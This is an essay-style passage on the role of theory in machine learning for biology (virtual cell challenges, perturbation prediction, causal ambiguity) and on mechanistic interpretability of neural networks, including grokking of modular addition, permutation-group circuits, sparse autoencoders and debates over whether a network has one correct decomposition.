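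Illumina (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, announced in November that its laboratory had won the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge. It credited its Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of CRISPR perturbations in more than 200 cell lines, according to AiSeek's *Illumina’s BioInsight AI Lab wins the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the winning score as 0.4399 and, according to its headline, all of the top seven used real experiments to find their answers. A model can win by doing better than the other entries even if it cannot replace an experiment.

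Deep learning models can now beat simple baselines on suitable measures, though not reliably on every measure or against every baseline. In their 2026 review, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues still find that foundation models often do no better than simpler approaches. The finding that perturbation data help more than further observational data has held up best, and laboratories are acting on it. In January 2026, Biohub announced a joint project with the Arc Institute and Tahoe Therapeutics to collect perturbation data from more than 120 million cells (Biohub, 2026). Some newer models also use biological knowledge again. Valence Labs' *TxPert*, for example, uses known biochemical relationships to predict the effects of perturbations that were not in its training data.

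### What biologists decide before training

Even a model with no built-in pathways learns from a table that biologists designed. Roohani and colleagues made most of the choices below for the 2025 Challenge. The normalisation is standard in the field.

| Choice | What researchers chose | Biological reason or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Units | mRNA molecules, counted by gene | Genes are the right parts, and mRNA reflects their activity |
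| Reference annotation | Probes that attach to known mRNA sequences | The list of human genes is good enough |
| Cell type | Embryonic stem cells | Their gene regulation differs from that of the cell lines in most earlier data |
| Way of switching genes off | CRISPR interference | It lowers mRNA directly, so the data show whether it worked |
| Genes to switch off | 300, with effects from barely visible to dramatic | Each must normally be active enough for a drop to be measurable |
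| Normalisation | Divide by the cell's total count, then take logarithms | Differences in the total are technical |

These choices limit what a model can find. Suppose that a normal cell yields 50,000 mRNA molecules, 100 of them from one gene, and that a perturbation halves all the mRNA in the cell. The perturbed cell yields 25,000 molecules, 50 of them from that gene. Dividing by the total gives 0.2% for both cells, so the data no longer show the halving when training starts.

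Whether two genes appear to interact also depends on whether the model uses a logarithmic scale. Suppose A raises a gene's count from 10 to 20 and B raises it from 10 to 30. Adding the effects on a logarithmic scale multiplies the fold changes and predicts 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, while adding the increases in raw count predicts 10 + 10 + 20 = 40. If the count with both is 40, A and B interact on the logarithmic scale but not on the raw scale. No amount of data can determine which scale is correct, because that depends on what a biologist means by two genes acting independently.

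The choice of units is probably the most restrictive theoretical choice. For example, the cyanobacterial clock keeps time through phosphate groups on finished proteins, which a table of mRNA levels does not record.

### The argument over theory-free science

In his 2008 essay "The End of Theory", Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, claimed that abundant data was making the scientific method obsolete. With enough data, he argued, researchers could rely on correlations instead of hypotheses about causes. Scientists have expressed milder versions of the idea. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, cites a report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute that describes the usual approach as searching a large dataset for patterns without considering where the data came from.

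In 2015 the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch distinguished two roles for theory in a study. Theory can frame the study from outside, by settling which question to ask and which variables to measure, or it can enter the analysis itself, as assumptions about which variables cause which. Pietsch held that data-intensive methods always need the first kind of theory but can do without the second. The choices in the table above are all theory of the first kind.

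scGPT has no built-in assumption about which gene acts on which, whereas GEARS takes such assumptions from the Gene Ontology. The additive baseline also contains a strong causal assumption, that two genes act independently. With this assumption, it outperformed networks that had to learn from data how effects combine in the test on double perturbations.

Termine and colleagues defend a version of Pietsch's claim that the analysis itself can do without theory. They call a step in building a model theory-indifferent if a person can carry it out with no knowledge of the field. Their main example is gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. It works the same way for cells and for share prices. An engineer could take a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, retrain it on images of knees,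 and get a detector for arthritis without learning anything about knees. Termine and colleagues contrast gradient descent with decomposition and localisation, which depend on domain theory.

They accept that the data contains theory, and call a model that inherits it "infected". But they do not count preparing data as part of building a model, because different people usually do the two jobs. This is a weak reason, since who does the work does not change what a result depends on. In the 2026 Challenge, Illumina prepared much of the data itself and credited its win to that data.

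In a footnote, Termine and colleagues limit their claim to accuracy on new cases that follow the same distribution as the training data. The knee detector, for example, only has to work on knees like those it trained on. The claim does not cover the 2026 Challenge, which tested predictions for cell lines whose perturbation data no model had trained on. Termine and colleagues leave open whether domain theory would help in such cases, and think philosophers should now ask when to use it.

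Andrews attacks the ideal of theory-free science more directly. Machine learning generalises from observed cases to new ones, and no set of observations justifies this without further assumptions. A related mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorems, is that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible world. Suppose that whether a trait appears depends in some unknown way on which of three genes are on, and a researcher has seen seven of the eight combinations. Half of the rules that fit those seven give "yes" for the eighth and half give "no", so a learner can do better than chance only by favouring some rules over others.

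This refutes the idea that a model can learn from data without any assumptions. But the assumption it needs may be a general one, such as a preference for simple or smooth rules, and need not come from biology. Andrews counts any prior conception of the subject as "theory", while Termine and colleagues mean knowledge of a particular field, so both can be right about gradient descent.

Andrews also argues from two practical cases. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes very well, and its designers used biology throughout. They supplied related proteins from other species, because parts that touch tend to evolve together, and they penalised predictions with impossible chemical bonds. The other case is a popular way of plotting single-cell data, which compresses thousands of dimensions into two so that researchers can look for clusters. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter applied it to a shape they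 already knew, and the plot hid the original structure and added groups that did not exist.

These cases differ in more than their use of theory. AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes were known, and its predictions could be checked against right answers, whereas the flat pictures usually have none. The perturbation benchmarks are a fairer comparison because every model is given the same test. Their results are mixed, and GEARS lost to a linear model even though it used the Gene Ontology.

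### Three mechanisms with one correlation

We can know which theory went into a model without knowing whether the model describes the correct mechanism. McCormick argues that many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations, and that language models make this more dangerous because they tend to turn a large set of possible explanations into one fluent story.

The smallest case needs only two genes, X and Y. Measure both as departures from their averages, in standard deviations, and suppose that their correlation is 0.8. X may act on Y, so that Y = 0.8X + noise. Y may act on X in the same way. Or a third gene, Z, may act on both, so that X and Y each equal about 0.89Z plus separate noise. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, all three mechanisms produce exactly the same pattern of X and Y, however many cells a researcher observes. But they disagree about what happens when someone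 intervenes:

| Mechanism | Change in Y after lowering X by 2 | Change in X after lowering Y by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X acts on Y | −1.6 | 0 |
| Y acts on X | 0 | −1.6 |
| Z acts on both | 0 | 0 |

Two experiments are enough to tell the three cases apart. A network trained to fill in hidden values can use X to predict Y equally well in all three, so that task doesn't teach it which one is right. This may be why pretraining on unperturbed cells helped so little in the 2025 comparison. A simpler possible explanation is that perturbation data resemble the test more closely. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

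Interventions also leave some questions open. If lowering X lowers Y, X may act on Y directly or through a chain of other genes and proteins. To find the chain, researchers must also disturb the intermediate steps, which they have to have measured or thought of first. In the fly clock, Hardin and colleagues showed that PER affected the mRNA of its own gene several years before anyone knew how.

### Learning mechanisms that can be reused

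Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, think the underlying problem is how researchers train models, because training a network only to predict doesn't require it to organise what it learns around causes. They cite a study in which models trained on planetary orbits predicted the paths accurately but did not learn Newton's mechanics. They also cite evidence that the internal patterns of single-cell models reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes regulate others.

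They propose what they call mechanistic world models, which would have three components. Variables describe the state of a system, and each has a type, such as position or mass. A mechanism is a rule that takes variables of certain types and gives new values for others. A structure specifies which variables each mechanism uses, and in which roles, and how the mechanisms connect. The computer would have to learn all three together, while favouring fewer mechanisms and reusing them.

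For example, the repression term in the Goodwin model, k / (K + Zⁿ), has one role for a repressor and another for the gene it represses. A model that had learned this rule from one pair of genes could apply it to another pair by assigning the new genes to those roles. For a new cell line, it would keep most of its rules and relearn only those that differ. It could also predict the effect of an intervention by changing one variable and following the consequences, and identify the experiment that would best distinguish between two candidate structures.

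This resembles Darden's schema instantiation, in which a biologist fills the roles in a known type of mechanism, except that the computer would also have to discover the types, which is hard. Posner and colleagues point out that nobody can recover the right variables from observation alone without some built-in preference, because infinitely many sets of variables fit equally well. They prefer few, simple and reusable mechanisms.

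The proposal therefore replaces assumptions about particular genes with a general assumption about how nature is organised. Posner and colleagues take part of this assumption from Simon's idea of near decomposability, so it carries the same risk. White fears that the parts of biochemical pathways may behave differently in every kind of cell. If proteins do, there will be few rules to reuse. A preference for simplicity can also favour a wrong mechanism, such as Neuberg's scheme for fermentation.

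## Neural networks that do arithmetic: taking a learned model apart

Some researchers study trained networks for their own sake and want to know how the weights turn an input into an output. Unlike biologists, they can read every weight, repeat any experiment exactly and change any number inside the network. But nobody designed how the network solves its task, so they have no plan that lists its parts.

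### When no unit has a task of its own

Bechtel and Richardson saw this problem early. In a chapter of *Discovering Complexity* on "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks, they consider what happens to decomposition when no unit has an intelligible task. Psychologists were then building connectionist models, small neural networks that learned tasks such as forming the past tense of English verbs. Often nobody can say what a single unit in such a network contributes to its task. *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* contrasts these networks with older psychological theories, in which every entity stood for something in particular and had its own supporting evidence.

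The book's second chapter, *Complex Systems and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguishes component systems from integrated systems. In a component system, researchers can find out what each part does by studying it alone. In an integrated system, the organisation of the whole largely determines what the parts do, and the system is only "minimally decomposable". A connectionist network looks like an extreme case of an integrated system, since retraining can give any unit a different role. According to *Network analyses in systems biology*, Bechtel and Richardson wrote in the 2010 edition of their book that decomposability may fail in complex biological networks, and left the philosophical work on these networks for later.

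Bechtel and Richardson allow a functional part to be spread across a system, so decomposition can still succeed when individual units have no tasks of their own. In a network, such a part could be a pattern of activity over hundreds of units. But hundreds of units allow infinitely many patterns, so a researcher needs some reason to pick a few of them.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network's activity encodes, and for circuits, which are connected parts of the network that compute some features from others.

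### Adding by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes apart a small network that adds modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with a single layer. It converts each input number into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. A step called attention combines the two lists, and 512 neurons process the result. The network then outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%,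 a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

To see how the trained network adds, picture a dial. Each number a corresponds to a turn through the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding supplies cos wa and sin wa, which give the position on the dial, and does the same for b. The attention step and the neurons then combine the two turns into one:

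cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For each possible answer c, the output layer turns the dial back by c:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

This score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. Wrapping at 113 needs no separate step, because 113 steps make a whole number of turns. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the idea is to represent numbers as rotations and compose them, and that the sines and cosines are only a means of doing this.

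One frequency would work in theory, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores high at 14 and 42 but very low at 35. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, the answer off by 8 would score 1.4, and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

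### How Fourier analysis picked out the parts

None of this is visible in any single weight. Tom Lieberum, a member of the team, noticed that activity inside the network rose and fell regularly as the input number increased. The standard tool for such patterns is Fourier analysis, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of regular waves. A list of 113 values becomes a constant plus waves that complete from 1 to 56 cycles over the list.

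This embedding had only six frequencies of any real size, whereas an arbitrary one would need all 56, and the rest of the network used five of those six. The researchers then looked at how each of the 512 neurons raises or lowers the scores of the 113 answers. Across the answers, these effects consisted almost entirely of waves at the same five frequencies. Each frequency has a cosine and a sine, which makes ten patterns, and each pattern has its own weighting of the 512 neurons. These ten weightings, which researchers call directions, are the parts in this decomposition.

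To check what the parts do, Nanda and colleagues gave the network every pair of numbers and measured the activity along each direction. Either cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b), at the expected frequency, explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in that activity.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity. Researchers can therefore sort most of the neurons into five groups by frequency, although a single neuron does not stand for a number or an answer.

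Fourier analysis supplied a short list of candidates for this network, as organic chemistry did for fermentation. The candidates suited the phenomenon because addition modulo 113 repeats with a fixed period. Ten other directions, each mixing several frequencies, could describe the same activity just as completely, but they would be like Craver's cubes of cell, because none of them would compute anything recognisable.

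### Removing and replacing the parts

Nanda and colleagues next altered the network and measured its loss, a penalty that is close to zero when the network assigns the right answer a probability near 1. Random guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
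| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also did serious damage, while removing any other frequency did none.

These are lesion experiments, like those that produced a misleading "Donkey Kong transistor" in the microprocessor study. They are much more informative here because the researchers already had an algorithm and could predict which removals would matter. The researchers also replaced neurons with formulas, a form of recomposition, and the network still worked. The remaining neurons are less well explained, but the network does slightly better without most of what the algorithm leaves out, so the part left out is probably noise.

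Knowing the parts also changed the account of how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training and measured how well the network would have done with only the five frequencies, and how well it would have done on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it built the rotation circuit, although its performance on unseen pairs barely changed. Then a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. Someone who tracked only accuracy would have thought that the network suddenly learned to add. These measurements can be made only after training, because they require the frequencies of the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when such a jump will come.

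### Other networks that add

A network can also add without multiplying sines by cosines. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks of a slightly different design take the average of the two points on the dial. The midpoint between a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The midpoint's direction depends on the sum, as it should, but its distance from the centre depends on the difference. When a and b are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives very little information, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes the algorithms found in networks without attention as independent of trigonometric identities. That slightly overstates the difference for this algorithm, since the numbers still lie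 on circles, but the operation is different. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same embeddings but add in different ways.

The rotation algorithm has also turned up in a very different kind of network, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined one trained to add numbers presented as pictures. In a simplified setting with one picture per number, Fourier analysis again revealed the identities for cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b). This is decent evidence that the parts are not peculiar to one transformer, but the analysis followed Nanda and colleagues' method, so it was well suited to finding the parts they had found.

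### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

Addition modulo 113 is a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, an element that changes nothing, and a way to undo every element. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained networks trained on such groups with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that replaces each element of a group with a matrix. Multiplying the matrices then gives the same result as combining the elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, whose entries are the sines and cosines of the earlier algorithm, so that algorithm is a special case. In general, they proposed, the network works in three steps:

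1. It converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Its neurons multiply these to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. This is largest when c = ab.

S₅ has six basic representations apart from the trivial one. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two of the six accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the "sign" representation uses a single number, which is 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, which matches the 16 entries of one matrix plus one number. When the researchers kept only the part of the scores that the two representations explain, the loss fell by 70%.

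Other networks trained from different random starting points also used representations, but not always the same ones or the same number. An explanation of one network therefore shows what kind of part to look for in another, but not which parts will be there.

Stander and colleagues gave a different account in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). A subgroup, which is a smaller group inside a larger one, divides the larger group into blocks of equal size called cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements of five objects that move the object in position 1 to position 3 form a coset.

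Suppose a neuron has to detect whether doing b and then a moves an object from position 1 to position 3. This happens exactly when b moves the object from position 1 to the position from which a moves an object to position 3. A network can check this by giving each of the five positions a different value, then adding the value for b's position and subtracting the value for a's. The result is zero exactly when the positions match. On this account, the neuron compares two blocks, and nothing in the network has to multiply matrices.

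The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. We can write a rearrangement as a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones that shows where each object goes. The standard representation is this table with a constant part removed. So if a neuron's output depends only on where b sends position 1, that output is also a combination of entries from the standard matrices, plus a constant.

The output scores also cannot show which account is right. Suppose each answer's score is the number of positions it sends to the right place. The correct answer scores five, and an answer with two objects swapped scores three. This score is always exactly one more than the trace in the standard representation, so scores built from cosets would also fit Chughtai and colleagues' formula. To decide between the accounts, researchers have to look at what the neurons do.

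Addition modulo 113 has no useful cosets because 113 is prime, so its only subgroups are the whole group and zero alone. Representation theory applies to groups with or without useful cosets. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues tried to overcome this limitation of cosets by using approximate ones. For example, at frequency 14 the numbers 0, 8, 16 and 24 land close together on the dial, so a neuron responds to them in nearly the same way. The researchers argue that this describes both the networks that multiply and those that average.

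In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues compared the explanations for S₅ with a stricter test. An explanation that captures how a network works should make it possible to prove that the network is accurate without checking every pair of inputs. Neither earlier explanation produced a useful guarantee, although each had passed its own team's tests. Wu and colleagues then described structure that both had missed. Using this fuller explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair.

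The mathematics each team brought to the problem clearly shaped the parts it reported. The matrices and the blocks both describe real regularities in the network, but a person who knew only one of the two theories would have had little reason to suspect that a second description existed.

### Letting data propose the parts of a language model

Language models occasionally do tasks, such as addition, for which a theory exists. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who knew about the rotation algorithm, looked for it in three mid-sized language models. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix and add them partly by rotation. But there is no mathematical theory of the operations needed to summarise a contract or understand a joke.

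Single neurons are a poor guide too, because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. If so, researchers need to find these directions without knowing in advance what they represent.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. It rebuilds each pattern of activity x in the language model from a dictionary of directions d:

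x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each strength f is zero or positive. In a common version, training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ, so that only a few directions are active at a time. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and name the direction, for example "the Golden Gate Bridge".

The autoencoder does not need a theory of language, but its penalty is an assumption about how the network is organised, and it can create parts that the network does not have. Suppose a language model uses one direction for French and another, at right angles to it, for legal text, each with strength 1. Rebuilding the activity for a French contract from these two directions incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the autoencoder has a spare direction halfway between them, it can rebuild the same activity with a penalty of √2, or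 about 1.41. It will therefore tend to represent French legal text as a separate part.

Researchers have tested whether autoencoders of different sizes learn the same features. A larger autoencoder often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In 2025 Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues applied a second autoencoder to the directions that a first had learned. It broke a direction for Einstein into pieces for scientists, Germany and famous people. They also found that larger autoencoders learn some features that smaller ones miss. A small autoencoder's set of features is therefore incomplete, and the features in a large one can often be broken down further.

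Repeated training runs can produce mostly different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 directions, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Some types of autoencoder were more stable than others. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

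The features' interpretability is also weak evidence. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied autoencoders to untrained transformers with random weights. An automated scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Presumably much of the structure came from the input text. Similarly, untrained versions of the biologically informed cancer networks could produce meaningful-looking maps.

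Parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides up a network's weights instead of its activity. If we compare the network to a yeast cell, using a sparse autoencoder is like looking for the intermediates of fermentation, and using parameter decomposition is like looking for the enzymes. The method writes the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that each is simple and any one input needs as few of them as possible.

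A tiny network shows how this narrows the choice. Suppose it doubles its first input and triples its second. We can write its weights as either of these sums:

[2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3]

[2 0; 0 3] = [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 2]

If only one input is active at a time, the upper sum needs only one component in each case, while the lower one always needs both. The method therefore selects the upper sum, which is also how a person would describe the network. But if the two inputs always occur together, one undivided component would be enough, and using few components conflicts with keeping them simple. The parts the method finds therefore depend on which data researchers choose and how they weigh these two aims.

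Braun and colleagues' method recovered the correct mechanisms in toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. A later version, from the same year, is less sensitive to its settings and easier to apply to larger networks. Toy networks are a sensible place to start because the results can be checked, but success there does not show that a language model has mechanisms of this kind.

Circuits raise a similar problem. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively on logical functions such as XOR. They often found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted the same circuit. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found that several algorithms could fit, and that the same algorithm could fit in several places. Philosophers had hoped to use localisation to choose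 between rival functional analyses of the mind. Although Méloux and colleagues could inspect and alter everything in their networks, the usual tests still left many candidates.

### Does a network have one correct decomposition?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They consider a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activity at every layer as well as its final output. This standard would exclude many circuits that only reproduce behaviour, but it may not distinguish between theories. In the permutation networks, a description in terms of matrices and one in terms of cosets can specify exactly the same activity for a neuron, and both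 would then be equally faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that these are one explanation in two notations, though it took several research teams to work out how the notations are related.

They also admit that the whole field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Modular addition supports this conjecture, but it is only one easy case.

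Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is "One True Decomposition" to find. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only correct one. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. Feature splitting would then be no more of a problem than the division of organs into cells.

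This answer works well for dictionaries of different sizes. It works much less well for Paulo and Belrose's result, because two runs with the same size, data and purpose do not correspond to two levels of description or two research aims. A pluralist can accept both runs if they are equally useful, but a researcher who wants to say which features a model relies on still has a problem.

Williams and colleagues make two other points that seem right whichever side one takes. They note that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for the thing in the world that it represents, which philosophers have long distinguished as vehicle and content. In the network that adds, the vehicle is a direction across 512 neurons, and the content is the cosine of a sum. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating the study of behaviour as a rival to the study of mechanisms. In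 the networks that average two points on a dial, for example, unusual difficulty with opposite pairs is a clue to the mechanism that anyone can look for without examining the network's internals.

### Borrowing strategies from the life sciences

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should investigate complex networks as biologists investigate organisms. They say that most work on explainable AI takes a divide-and-conquer approach, producing separate tools for separate questions, such as which parts of an image influenced a decision. These tools can be useful, but they do not show how the system works as a whole or what it will do with an unfamiliar input. To find this out, Kästner and Crook recommend a coordinated programme of decomposition, localisation and experimental manipulation.

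One example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the label as important does not explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers found neurons inside the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

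The example is persuasive, but it is a favourable case because single neurons happened to have tasks that people could interpret. Kästner and Crook want an account of a network's whole functional organisation, and they accept that this will take more time and labour than using separate tools. Nanda and colleagues report that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort, even though their network had only one layer and one task. The life sciences needed domain knowledge as well as strategy. Biochemists who looked for the steps of fermentation already knew a lot of chemistry, and nobody yet has equivalent knowledge for most of what a language model does.

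Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies Bechtel and Richardson's procedure to networks more directly and adds recomposition. Rabiza sees no reason in principle why the approach should fail, given that the brain inspired neural networks. This is weak support, because neural networks resemble brains only loosely and decomposition has had mixed results on brains too.

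Rabiza's main case from image recognition is better support. Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They worked out an algorithm from the circuit's weights and implemented it from scratch in a new network. This tests an explanation much more severely than labelling features, because nobody could work out which weights to write from a list of plausible names. The work also depended on knowing what to look for. Around 1960, physiologists had described cells in the cat visual system that respond to edges and lines, so a curve detector that combines short lines was a natural candidate.
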